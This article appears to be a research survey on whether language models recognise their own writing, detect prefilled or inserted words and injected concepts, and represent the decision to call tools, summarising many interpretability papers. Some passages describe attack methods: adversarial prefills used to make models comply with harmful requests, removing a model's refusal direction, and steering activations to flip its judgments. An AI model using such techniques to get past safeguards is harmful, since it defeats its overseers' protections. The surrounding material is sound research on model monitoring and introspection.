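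The account is plausible but speculative. G. measured entropies, which describe the model's confidence before each word, but the test requires the probabilities of the words that actually appeared. One rule chose between two entropy measures based on how distinctive the reader was. Its predictions for readers left out of the fitting had an average correlation of only 0.47 with those readers' claims. The account also does not cover the ordinary assistant, because comparing the assistant with itself always gives a ratio of 1. G. tried using the base model as the assistant's reference, but this did not solve the problem.

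Memorised text rules out the simpler explanation that the model labels any predictable text as its own. Its predictions have very low entropy on famous passages, such as the Declaration of Independence, yet it gives "Me" a probability near zero. This may be because it can identify who wrote them. G. found that the model is good at identifying famous human authors from short extracts, and that this ability seems to share some features with self-recognition, including the layers and positions where the answer forms.

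### No single direction captures the judgment

G. also looked for a direction that would predict the model's answers, but no probe's output had a correlation above about 0.6 with the probability of "Me". Steering the first 29 layers along an entropy direction, at every position, pushed that probability up to 0.99 or down to 0.05 for both the model's summaries and human ones. As in the smaller model, steering overrode the distinction between the two instead of sharpening it.

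Oddly, the effect depends on which tokens are steered. When G. steered only the tokens of the summary, the probability of "Me" for the model's own summaries fell to about 0.06 in both directions. Steering only the tokens before the summary raised the probability for human summaries from 0.16 to 0.71. Most of the direction's effect came from a component that tracks a running average of entropy over the preceding text. G. concludes that the judgment depends on several overlapping signals spread over the context. The steering result could also mean that the edit changes the model's general tendency to answer "Me" before it processes the summary.

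### Activations that separate texts when answers do not

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cognitive Surgery* that models represent the difference between their own text and others' but don't express it in their answers. They tested three 8-billion-parameter models on single answers to questions. When asked directly whether they had written an answer, the models were right 39% to 49% of the time on average.

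The researchers then took the final-layer activation h at the last token of the prompt. For the model's texts and for the other texts, they found the 64 directions that captured the most of these activations, and stored them as the columns of V_s and V_o. They assigned a new text to the model if

‖V_sᵀh‖ > ‖V_oᵀh‖.

Finally, they edited h by adding 100 times the output direction of the word that matched this verdict. Average accuracy rose to 83% for Qwen3-8B, 66% for Llama-3.1-8B and 88% for a DeepSeek model.

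The edit only makes the model output an outside classifier's verdict, and it would raise accuracy just as well if the verdict came from a person with an answer key. The higher accuracy is therefore not evidence of the hidden awareness that the paper says the edit awakens. The result does show that the final layer contains information that distinguishes the texts. For Qwen, the method reached 99.5% against human text but 66% against Llama's and 74% against DeepSeek's. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weak direct answers to information lost when the model turns its activation into word probabilities. But any yes-or-no answer discards most of an activation, so this does not explain why the information about authorship is lost in particular.

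In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) examined the gap more closely with a related question, whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Linear probes on six base models and their chat versions separated the two kinds of text well. So did classifiers that only counted short word sequences, which means much of the signal was available to any reader. The models' own answers did not separate the texts and often ranked them in the wrong order.

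Laubrock measured this with the sensitivity index d′ from psychology. If a model calls a share H of AI texts "AI" and a share F of human texts "AI",

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into a distance from the centre of a normal curve. A reluctance to say "AI" lowers both H and F and can leave d′ unchanged. A negative d′ means that the model treats the evidence backwards. Chat training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average. In the two model families with published checkpoints, the drop arose when developers trained the model to imitate example conversations. From the middle layers on, Laubrock could transfer the change between checkpoints by swapping activations at positions after the text, but not at the text itself. The change in those layers therefore affected how the models used the information more than how they stored it.

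A small amount of training could change this use in either direction. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts improved the answers on newspaper and textbook material but reversed them on chat messages.

In the pilot study, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 mostly failed to recognise short messages they had written in the style of a group chat, calling at most 7% and 14% of them AI-written, respectively. Opus's stated confidence still ranked AI messages above human ones fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.90 depending on the prompt, so it could distinguish the two better than its few "AI" answers suggest. GPT-5.4-mini's confidence tended to rank human messages above AI ones, with an AUROC of 0.20 to 0.34.

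### "Mine" or "machine-written"?

In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) trained a linear classifier on a model's activations, averaged over a short news summary. The classifier distinguished the model's summaries from human ones with an AUROC of about 0.99 for all four models tested, even when the model was not given the article. Perplexity worked equally well with the article but no better than chance without it. Converting the texts to lower case, removing punctuation and matching their lengths changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. However, because the model's summaries are also machine-written, comparing them with human ones cannot show whether the classifier detects the model's own writing or machine writing in general.

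The researchers' test on other models' summaries suggests that what they call self-recognition covers a broader category than the model's own writing. Each row of the table represents a classifier trained on one model's texts and activations, and each column shows the classifier's accuracy when a different model wrote the machine summaries.

| Classifier trained on | Ministral-3-8B text | Llama-3.1-8B text | Llama-3.2-3B text | Llama-3.2-1B text |
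|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 99.9% | 80.9% | 80.7% | 77.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.7% | 98.0% | 96.3% | 93.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98.6% | 96.5% | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 98.1% | 94.9% | 95.1% | 97.7% |

The classifier for Llama-3.1-8B labels Ministral's summaries as Llama's slightly more often than it labels Llama's own summaries that way. A classifier that detected Llama's writing should reject Ministral's summaries. The Ministral classifier is more selective, but it still labels most Llama summaries as Ministral's.

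General-purpose probes for machine-written text work in much the same way. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Llama-3-8B's activations, using text from many generators, domains and languages. The probes reached nearly full performance with fewer than 100 examples and outperformed non-linear probes. Probes trained on different datasets found closely aligned directions. Scores for human-written texts also rose with how heavily an AI had edited them.

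A network's activations can contain a strong direction for machine-written text that is not specific to the network's own writing. To show that a model represents text as its own, a probe must distinguish the model's text from that of closely related models, and do so more accurately on that model's activations than on another's. Zhou and colleagues tested their method against text from other models and found it much less accurate than against human text, but they did not repeat the test on another model's activations.

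### Signatures planted by steering

Ardoin and colleagues also created an artificial signature, which is separate from natural recognition. While a model wrote, they steered a middle layer with a fixed random vector at every token. They set 99.7% of the vector's coordinates to zero, which damaged the text less than a vector with no zeros. They then fed the finished text to an unsteered copy of the model and trained a small non-linear network to tell from the copy's activations which of two vectors had been used. For Llama-3.1-8B, the network reached an F1 score of 0.99 on whole texts. Comparing the activations directly with the two vectors, without training, was 85% accurate.

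Only the text passes between the two runs, so steering must have changed the choice of words in a way that partly recreates the vector when the same model reads them. The effect depends on the architecture, since detection fell to roughly chance when Llama read steered text written by Ministral.

This is a promising way to mark a model's output, but it doesn't show that the model recognises its own writing, because the researchers chose the signal and their classifier retrieved it. An unsteered model's writing contains no such vector, and there is no reason to expect the model to check for one.

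### Networks trained to recognise an author

A network can also learn to recognise one author's style without any representation of itself. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues, 2026) studied networks trained to do this on scholarly papers. Given a passage, the network must score another passage by the same group of authors above one by different authors in the same field.

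All the networks started from the same pretrained model and used the same data and loss formula. They differed in how they turned two passages into a score, which changes what the training rewards. Mean pooling averages the token vectors of each passage and compares the averages. Late interaction compares the tokens directly:

score = Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, bⱼ),

where aᵢ and bⱼ are the token vectors of the two passages. With mean pooling, every token receives an equal share of the training signal, and the network has to gather evidence of authorship into a form that survives averaging. With late interaction, only the best-matching tokens receive a signal, so the network can keep refining individual tokens until late in its computation.

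With late interaction, 49% of the matching passages appeared in the top 20 results, compared with 12% with mean pooling. Yet linear probes for features such as word length and punctuation gave nearly identical results in every network and layer, even in a network never trained on authorship. The methods did differ when the researchers patched activations from the right passage into the run on the wrong one. This restored the correct ranking in at least three-quarters of cases from layer 10 with mean pooling, but only from layer 16 with late interaction.

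The exact layers are uncertain. If a patch replaced a layer's activations at every token, all later layers would compute what they compute for the right passage, so patching any layer should restore the ranking. Patching early layers did not, so the intervention must have been narrower than the paper describes. The test also used only 148 sets of passages and one pretrained model. Still, the same features of style can be equally readable in two networks that differ fourfold in how well they recognise authors.

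Ordinary chat training includes no such task. It does not reward a model for concentrating evidence of who wrote a text in one layer or direction, which may be why G. found the signal spread across many of them.

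## Can a model tell whether it chose the words in its own reply?

A chat model reading its own reply has more to go on than style, namely how well each token fits the prediction that the model made just before it. This fit has an exact form. The surprise of a token is S = −ln p(token), where p is the probability that the model gave it. If the model draws tokens from its own predictions, their average surprise equals the entropy H of the prediction:

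average S = Σ p(v)·(−ln p(v)) = H.

Suppose the model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. The surprise S is 0.11 for the first word and 2.30 for the second, and the entropy H is 0.33. Over many such choices, the model's own words have an average surprise of 0.33, while the words of a person who picks the less likely one half the time average 1.20. The gap S − H is therefore evidence about whether the model chose the words, except when a person inserts only likely words.

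### Disowning an inserted word

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, tests whether Claude models can tell when they did not choose a word in their own reply. In each trial, Lindsey gave the model a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and asked which word came to mind. Lindsey filled in the reply with a random word, such as "bread", then asked whether the model had meant to say it or had said it by accident. The models usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

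Lindsey then tried to make the model accept the word as its own. To build a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. Adding this vector to the tokens of the sentence that precedes the inserted word made Claude Opus 4.1 disown "bread" less often. In the published examples, the model also invented a reason why bread had come to mind. Across 50 sentence-word pairs, the matching vector had a larger effect than the vector for another word chosen at random. Adding the matching vector after the inserted word, while the model read the question about it, had no similar effect.

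The drop in disowned words was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and smaller in many of the other Claude models. In Opus 4.1, the injection worked only in some layers, and its effect peaked slightly past the middle of the network.

The injection changes the model's answer but not the text, so the answer must depend on activations that the model computed before the word appeared. Lindsey interprets these as a stored intention to say a certain word. Another explanation, which assumes less, is that the injection makes the model process the sentence as if it were related to bread, so "bread" looks like a reasonable reply when the question arrives. The vector comes from the moment before the model starts talking about bread, which favours Lindsey's interpretation but does not rule out the other.

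Under both explanations, the injected state makes the model claim a word it did not choose, which is the kind of misrepresentation Harding's criteria require.

### Four conditions for introspection

Lindsey calls a model's description of its own internal state introspective only if it meets four conditions. The first two are *accuracy*, meaning that the description is true, and *grounding*, meaning that it would change if the state changed. A model that calls itself a transformer because it learned to say so in training is accurate but not grounded.

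*Internality* requires the state to influence the description from inside the network, not through words the model has already produced. A model steered to keep mentioning the sea could detect the pattern by reading its own earlier sentences, but so could any other reader. The last condition, *metacognitive representation*, requires the model to register a fact about its state before putting it into words. A model does not meet this condition if an injection simply makes it more likely to say "love" and it therefore completes the sentence "I am thinking about" with "love".

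Lindsey did not show the last condition directly. The indirect evidence comes from questions that a model can't answer just by saying the injected concept. Injecting "bread" may make a model more likely to say that word, but answering "Did you mean to say that?" takes a further step, which could be simple. Lindsey suggests that certain attention heads may compare the word that appeared with the word the model had predicted. This would require matching two vectors, but not representing having had an intention. Such a comparison would not be metacognition in Lindsey's sense, but it would be enough to distinguish chosen words from inserted ones.

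### Lower entropy on a model's own text

A model might also react to its own words without being asked about them. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of a model's predictions as it read different texts. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median was 0.02 nats (units of entropy based on the natural logarithm) on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web text. These texts differ in format, role and subject as well as author.

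In a stricter comparison, five chat models from different developers answered the same 20 questions. Each model then read all the answers in the assistant's slot, and each had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If the differences came only from some answers being easier to predict, all five models would have had their lowest entropy on the same model's answers. Llama also had its lowest entropy on its own answers when they were in a user message or outside any chat format, though the gap was largest in the assistant's slot. Llama's base model did not have its lowest entropy on those answers.

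The gap grew with model size, from close to zero at about 2 billion parameters to 0.1–0.4 nats at about 70 billion.

To find out when the effect arises, Asvin G. and Lindsey compared published checkpoints of OLMo-3, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Its developers first trained the base model to imitate example conversations (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). They then trained it to prefer the better of two replies (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), and finally rewarded it for answers that a program can check (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR). The table compares each checkpoint's entropy on its own text with its average entropy on text from other models.

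| Checkpoint | Assistant's slot | User's slot | No chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | About equal | About equal | About equal |
| After SFT | Lower on own text | Higher on own text | Higher on own text |
| After DPO | Lower on own text | Lower on own text | Lower on own text |
| After RLVR | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with a wider gap |

The effect depends on the role tag at first but not later. It appears before the model has trained on its own output, since SFT and DPO both used existing text. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that this training makes the model more confident in the assistant's slot, so its own replies contain fewer surprises, which makes it even more confident.

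These comparisons across checkpoints and sizes are weaker evidence than the comparison among five models. Each checkpoint read only its own text, so a later checkpoint may have a wider gap partly because it writes text that is more predictable for any reader. Having every checkpoint read every other checkpoint's text would show how much this contributes to the gap.

### Decodable entropy and causal surprise

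Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for the internal quantities behind the effect in Llama-3.1-70B. They sorted activations into bins by quantities such as the entropy of the next-token prediction or the surprise of the latest token, then averaged the activations in each bin. The averages for each quantity formed an ordered curve in activation space, so all the quantities were easy to decode.

The bins for the entropy of the coming prediction covered a range of 0.93 nats, but steering the activations towards individual bins across that whole range changed the entropy of the output by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 in web text. In contrast, steering towards higher or lower surprise changed the output entropy by roughly as much as the bins differed. The comparison is not exact because the surprise edits covered more layers, but the entropy edits pushed the activations three times as far relative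 to the distance between bins.

The entropy of a prediction summarises a result that the network computes without using the entropy, so a trace of it can exist without affecting anything, like the unused unit in toy network C. The surprise of the latest token is new information, which the network can use to estimate how predictable the following text will be.

A second test changed only the text. The researchers fixed a context with entropy H, appended one token with surprise S, and measured the new entropy H′. The results roughly followed a straight line,

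(H′ − H)/H ≈ *a*·(S − H)/H + β.

The slope *a* was similar for a base model reading web text, the chat model reading web text and the chat model starting a reply. The offset β was near zero on web text and strongly negative in the chat format. With invented values of *a* = 0.2, H = 1 and β = 0, a token of surprise 1 leaves the entropy at 1, and a token of surprise 3 raises it to 1.4. If β is −0.3 instead, the resulting entropies are 0.7 and 1.1. In a chat, the model therefore becomes more confident even after a token exactly as surprising as it expected. Part of this drop may come from the choice of positions, because every chat context ended where the reply begins, and the first word often settles much of what follows.

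A network that grows more confident after unsurprising tokens will have lower entropy on its own text without representing anything as "mine". Asvin G. and Lindsey leave open whether, and how, the model encodes the distinction between its own text and other text. When the model read its own replies, the curves for surprise and entropy lay in directions nearly unrelated to those found when it read a small Qwen model's replies in the same conversation format. This may be a sign that the model encodes authorship, but the two sets of replies also differed in style, which could explain the shift.

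### Swapping the stored intention

Chat models often settle on a topic before their first word. In all eight subject areas tested, with prompts such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", the chat model's most common topic came up more often over 50 attempts than the base model's did. When a prefill forced the chat model onto another topic, the entropy of the rest of the reply rose in every area. In the base model the entropy fell, presumably because the topic was still open and the prefill narrowed it.

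Asvin G. and Lindsey also told the model that someone might have written the start of its reply, and after it had answered, they asked it whether this had happened. To find out what the model's judgment depends on, they edited its keys and values, the stored vectors through which later tokens retrieve information from earlier ones. They replaced those for the user's prompt, "Think of a food", with those computed from a matching specific prompt, "Describe haggis". Because they could do this after the model had finished its answer, the edit left the answer and its activations unchanged.

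The edit worked in both directions. When the model had chosen a food freely, the edit made it report a prefill that had not happened. This succeeded in all eight subject areas for at least one timing of the edit, and in five of them when the edit began at the first token. When the researchers had prefilled "Haggis is", the edit made the model report the words as its own. They tested this second direction in the five areas where short prefills reliably triggered detection. The edit lowered the probability of a "prefilled" verdict from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth.

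These results show that the verdict depends on a comparison between the reply and what the model stored while reading the prompt, but not that what it stored is an intention. The swapped vectors come from a prompt that names haggis, so they also carry the request. A model that only checked whether its answer fits the question would reject a paragraph on pizza after "Describe haggis" and accept one on haggis. To isolate the intention, researchers could swap vectors between two wordings of "Think of a food" that make the same request but lead the model to choose different foods. This objection applies less to Lindsey's experiment with the inserted word, because no version of the prompt called for bread.

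The same experiment separates the explicit verdict from the implicit drop in entropy. The researchers split the effect of the swap into a part along the directions for entropy and surprise and a part at right angles to them. Only the part at right angles changed the verdict, and it reproduced the whole effect. The information that reverses the verdict therefore does not travel through the surprise signal. Surprise might still contribute to ordinary verdicts in some other way, since the test covers only what the swap changes. This would explain why Ackerman and Panickssery found that perplexity, a measure of average surprise, barely predicted a model's claims of authorship.

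### How well models notice ordinary prefills

An out-of-place word is an easy case. In *Prefill awareness*, Africa, Souly and colleagues tested whether models notice tampering with their earlier messages. They found the ability inconsistent across models and datasets, shallow, and rarely visible unless someone asks about it.

A model can also answer correctly without representing who chose the words. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, prefilled replies to make ten open models comply with harmful requests, then asked the models whether they had intended those replies. The models answered yes in 25.3% of cases on average, and none was reliable. When the researchers removed the direction that drives refusals from the models' weights, the difference between the answers about prefilled and natural replies almost disappeared. Much of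 the apparent recognition may therefore have been a judgment that the model would not give a harmful reply. Asking about outside tampering instead of intention produced different answers, and training that improved one kind of answer did not improve the other. If the models had stored a single fact about who chose the words, it should have informed both kinds of answer.

### Noticing an injected concept

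Most research on introspection in language models concerns a different ability, noticing that someone has altered the model's activations. Lindsey told models that a researcher might inject a "thought", then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 both noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. Claude's released versions gave no false reports in 100 trials without an injection, while base models did no better than chance. The best layer for Opus 4.1 was about two-thirds of the way through the network. Injecting there had no effect on whether the model accepted an inserted word, so it evidently uses different mechanisms to detect injected concepts and to judge inserted words.

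The simplest explanation for such reports is that injection makes a model more likely to say yes to any question, and this seems to hold for some small models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared answers to the question about injected thoughts with answers to factual questions whose correct answer is no, across 40 combinations of injection layer and strength. The shift towards "yes" was almost identical for both (correlation 0.999). Lindsey found no such shift in Opus 4.1 on 20 control questions.

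In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models and used stranger controls. At its best layer, Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 31.7%, counting only coherent answers. Neither gave a false report in trials without an injection (30 for Qwen, 50 for Llama). But at many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injected thought in another model as in itself. Even at one of the better layers, it agreed in 29% of trials that it now felt as if it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Its detection of its own injections stayed above these rates at the better layers, so some detection remains after subtracting the bias toward agreeing, but much less than 53.9%.

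The models were also poor at naming the concept, with correct answers never exceeding 14% at any layer. "Apple" made up 75% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess. When the researchers stopped steering at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected injections about as often but mentioned the right concept much less at later layers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and that continued steering later pushes the right word into the reply.

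### How much depends on the prompt

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed it before asking the model whether a concept had been injected. The model's answer therefore could not be a response to a continuing disturbance or to odd words in its own output. Without further information, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without one. After it read a document on how a model might access its earlier states, those probabilities rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. Accuracy in the table is the average over trials with and without an injection, so guessing gives 50%.

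| Question | Text added to the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone inject a concept into your activations? | None | 50.1% |
| The same | Document on introspection | 69.6% |
| Does a concept seem especially salient? | None | 68% |
| The same | Meaningless filler | 84% |

Filler text improved answers to the vague question more than any relevant document did, and falsely telling the model that someone had retrained its weights helped about as much as telling it the truth. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document on introspection lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%. A failure with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability, and a success is weak evidence of what the model will report in ordinary use.

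The internal signal was more robust than the model's answers. The researchers converted activations from intermediate layers into word probabilities. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply before the output. With the best prompt, the model's choice from a list of nine concepts carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the injected concept. This seems to contradict Lederman and Mahowald, who reply that steering alone makes the injected concept a more likely answer, whether or not the model has recognised it.

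### Self-knowledge or sensitivity to anything unusual?

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that some models detect injections but question what those models are detecting. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues added a third condition in which the prompt says that the model is obsessed with a concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept. This makes the model's state unusual through text alone.

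Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had passed the original test, often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama scored near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also failed the three-way test after passing the two-way one.

Singh and colleagues hold that introspection in the strong sense requires a state that represents something *about* another state. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector exceeds a certain length could detect injections reliably without any such representation. They add that passing their three-way test would not prove introspection, because a simple detector could learn to recognize the pattern each disturbance produces.

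*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) rejects the contrast between introspection and anomaly detection. It argues that detecting an internal change counts as introspection under Lindsey's criteria if the report depends on the change through an internal route and does not merely translate the change into an answer. The dispute is partly about what "introspection" means, but the result of the three-way test matters for authorship under either definition, because it shows that these models were bad at identifying a thought's source, whether the prompt or something else.

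Fine-tuning can make models better at detecting injected concepts. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, cite work by Rivera and Africa in which a fine-tuned model detected up to 95.5% of injections of new concepts and gave no false reports. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) uses such a model to check its measurements and reports a sensitivity d′ of 5.15 on new directions. Because the method detects the ability in a model trained to have it, a null result on a model without that training is more informative.

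### A circuit for detecting injections

Macar and colleagues injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of Gemma3-27B's 62 layers and used transcoders to trace how the model detects an injection. Without an injection, a set of "gate" features in later layers makes the model more likely to answer "No". An injection activates many "evidence carrier" features just after the injected layer. Each carrier responds to a disturbance in a particular direction, and together they suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "Yes".

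Interventions support each step. Holding the 200 strongest gates at their normal level during an injection cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying their suppressed level into runs without an injection made the model falsely report one in up to 25.1% of trials, so suppressing the gates is only partly sufficient to produce a report. Removing all the carriers roughly doubled the main gate's activity. No small group of carriers was essential, since there are hundreds of thousands of them.

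The circuit is also evidence against the idea that some concept vectors happen to point towards "yes", because the features that most promote "Yes" had no meaningful causal effect. The researchers also took pairs of easily detected concepts and steered in both directions along the difference between them. In 23.3% of pairs, both directions triggered detection, which could not happen if detection depended on a single direction.

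The circuit does not resolve the objection from Singh and colleagues. It turns many signs of an unusual state into one answer, and none of the steps that Macar and colleagues describe would distinguish an altered activation from a strange prompt. In that respect, it works like the anomaly detector that Singh and colleagues suspected.

The circuit also doesn't explain how a model recognises its own words. A prefill changes only the text, while an injection changes only the network's computation. Lederman and Mahowald happened to combine the two when they replaced the model's "Ok" with an unrelated word such as "Bread". Without an injection, neither model ever reported an injected thought, even though its own message contained a word it had not chosen.

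Training stages and removing the refusal direction also affect the two abilities differently. In the OLMo checkpoints, lower entropy on the model's own replies appeared after SFT, but Macar and colleagues found that OLMo-3.1-32B could not distinguish injections from controls until after DPO. Removing the refusal direction from Gemma raised its detection of injections from 10.8% to 63.8%, with 7.3% false reports, because the model had learned to deny having thoughts at all. In the models that Nguyen and colleagues tested, removing that direction made them judge prefilled replies and their own almost the same way.

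## Does a model represent handing a task to a tool or another agent?

Many chat models open a tool call with a special token, so the decision to use a tool depends on the prediction of one token. This makes delegation easier to study than authorship, but it ties the decision to an output format. A direction that makes a model call a tool might represent handing over a task, or only the start of a block of structured text.

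### Predicting that a model will fail alone

If a model represents its need for help, its activations should contain some sign that it would fail alone. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for such a sign in six models with 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They made each model answer without tools and labelled a task "tool needed" if the model failed. They then fitted a linear probe to predict this label from the activations of all layers at the last token of the prompt. On 2,250 test tasks, the AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96.

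The tasks came from 15 settings, such as arithmetic, factual questions and tracing a program, at three levels of difficulty. An easy task might be 20 + 20 or the capital of France, and a hard one might involve numbers in the trillions or an invented place. A reader could predict many of the failures from the tasks alone. Within a single level of difficulty, the AUROC was still 0.83 to 0.96, but a probe could also learn which of the 15 settings a model usually fails.

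The researchers also trained a second probe only to separate easy tasks from hard ones, and used each probe to decide when Qwen3-4B should call a tool. At similar numbers of calls (0.46 and 0.47 per task), accuracy was 84.8% with the original probe and 82.2% with the difficulty probe. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the original probe could still be picking up surface cues to difficulty. When they applied it to six sets of search questions, its AUROC was only 0.67 to 0.80.

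The researchers used the probe's output to choose a sentence, such as "I need to use a tool for this question," and prefilled the model's reply with it. With a moderate threshold, this cut Qwen3-4B's calls from 0.94 to 0.58 per task, while accuracy fell from 89.2% to 88.5%. At about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 90.4%, compared with 87.1% when the sentence was based on the model's own answer about whether it could manage without tools. The probe thus extracts information that the model's answers express less well. But the decision comes from a classifier outside the model, as it did when Zhou and colleagues edited models' claims of authorship. *Local or Escalate?* (2026) describes a similar setup for speech models, in which a probe predicts failure and a threshold outside the model determines whether to pass the question on.

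### Need and action in the same model

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, applied a stricter standard. They ran each of four models ten times on every question without tools, and counted a tool as necessary for that model if any answer was wrong. They then offered the model a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether it called it. The table gives results for 4,000 arithmetic problems. The mismatch is the share of problems on which the model called an unnecessary tool or failed to call a necessary one.

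| Model | Problems that needed a tool | Called when needed | Called when not needed | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 76% | 45% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 30% | 15% | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 26% | 14% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52% | 25% | 31% | 54.0% |

On 817 factual questions, the mismatch was between 30.8% and 41.8%.

These figures combine unnecessary calculator calls with failures to use the calculator when it was needed. Using it for a sum that the model gets right ten times out of ten wastes a call, while guessing at a sum the model often gets wrong is likely to produce a wrong answer. A model that never used the calculator would have a mismatch equal to the first column, which is lower than the actual mismatch for three of the four models. The label also depends on the number of runs. On average, the researchers labeled 26% of the arithmetic problems as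 needing a tool when they used five runs per problem, and 35% when they used fifteen.

A linear probe predicted need better on arithmetic than on factual questions. On arithmetic, the Matthews correlation coefficient exceeded 0.4 across much of the middle and late layers in most models, while far fewer layers and positions reached that level on factual questions. The same contrast appeared in Llama-3.1-70B, where 86% of layer-position combinations reached 0.4 on arithmetic but only 40% did on factual questions. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a long sum looks hard, while the wording of a factual question gives little clue to whether the model knows the answer. If so, the probe may partly be detecting the length of the problem on arithmetic.

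A second probe, trained to predict whether the model would call a tool, did well on both kinds of question. Its direction overlapped with the direction for need in some middle layers, but the two directions were almost at right angles at the last token and in the late layers, where the model selects its next token. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the cosine between them at the final layer was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on factual questions.

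Cheng and colleagues think this explains why need fails to turn into action, but two directions can be at right angles even if one quantity helps determine the other. Suppose that *n* is the need for a tool, *e* is a general readiness to call tools, and a network stores the pair (*n* + *e*, *e*). A probe for need subtracts the second number from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). If the network calls a tool whenever the sum of the two numbers, *n* + 2*e*, is large enough, the direction for action is (1, 1). These directions are at right angles, yet raising *n* by 1 raises the sum by 1. In three of the four real models, calls were also more common when the model needed a tool, so need and action were not independent.

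The paper's analysis of errors has a related weakness. Cheng and colleagues count a model as knowing whether it needs a tool if the need probe classifies the question correctly, and they attribute most mismatches to the step from knowing to acting. But the probe was trained on the true labels, so if it were perfect, every mismatch would be attributed to that step, whatever the model itself had computed. The result shows that information about likely failure is often available when the model decides, and that the decision often conflicts with that information, but it does not show that the model forms a judgment and then ignores it.

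The researchers intervened only on the direction for action. Steering along it corrected at least 94.5% of the mismatched arithmetic cases and 66% to 99% of the factual ones in the two models tested. They did not steer along the direction for need, because no output faithfully shows what a model believes about its own limits, and they describe their evidence about need as correlational. But if need contributes to the decision, steering along its direction should change how often the model calls a tool, which can be measured without such an output.

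### One verb that changes the decision

The best causal evidence concerns the decision to call a tool. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a programming task and a tool for writing files. They varied only the first verb of the request. "Save the function body in solve.py" leads the model to call the tool, while "Explore the function body in solve.py" leads it to answer in text. They used five verbs of each kind and built 500 pairs of prompts, 300 to find the mechanism and 200 to test it. They kept only pairs in which the verb had this effect, so by design, before any edit, the model calls the tool for 100% of the prompts with verbs like "save" and 0% of those with verbs like "explore".

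The researchers switched off the model's written reasoning, so the first token of its reply showed whether it had decided to call a tool. To locate this decision, they patched activations from the "save" prompt into the run on the "explore" prompt. In early layers, patching worked at the verb. In later layers, it worked at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts how its reply begins. At layer 24 of 36, patching only this position produced a tool call for every test prompt.

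Gong and colleagues then took the difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt at that layer and position, and averaged it over the 300 pairs. They call this average the tool-call vector. They added it to the activations for analysis verbs such as "explore" and subtracted it from the activations for action verbs such as "save".

| Edit | Logit of the call token before | Logit after | Calls before | Calls after |
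|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add to prompts with analysis verbs | 25.11 | 32.50 | 0% | 100% |
| Subtract from prompts with action verbs | 32.28 | 24.80 | 100% | 0% |

The gap between the unedited prompts is 32.28 − 25.11 = 7.17. With the ratios defined earlier,

sufficiency = (32.50 − 25.11) / 7.17 = 1.03,

necessity = (32.28 − 24.80) / 7.17 = 1.04.

Both edits therefore had a slightly larger effect than changing the verb. In a separate control, a random vector of the same length produced calls on 18.7% of the prompts with analysis verbs and prevented 2.3% of the calls on the others. The necessity figure warrants some caution because subtracting a fixed vector steers the network without replacing what it computed for that prompt.

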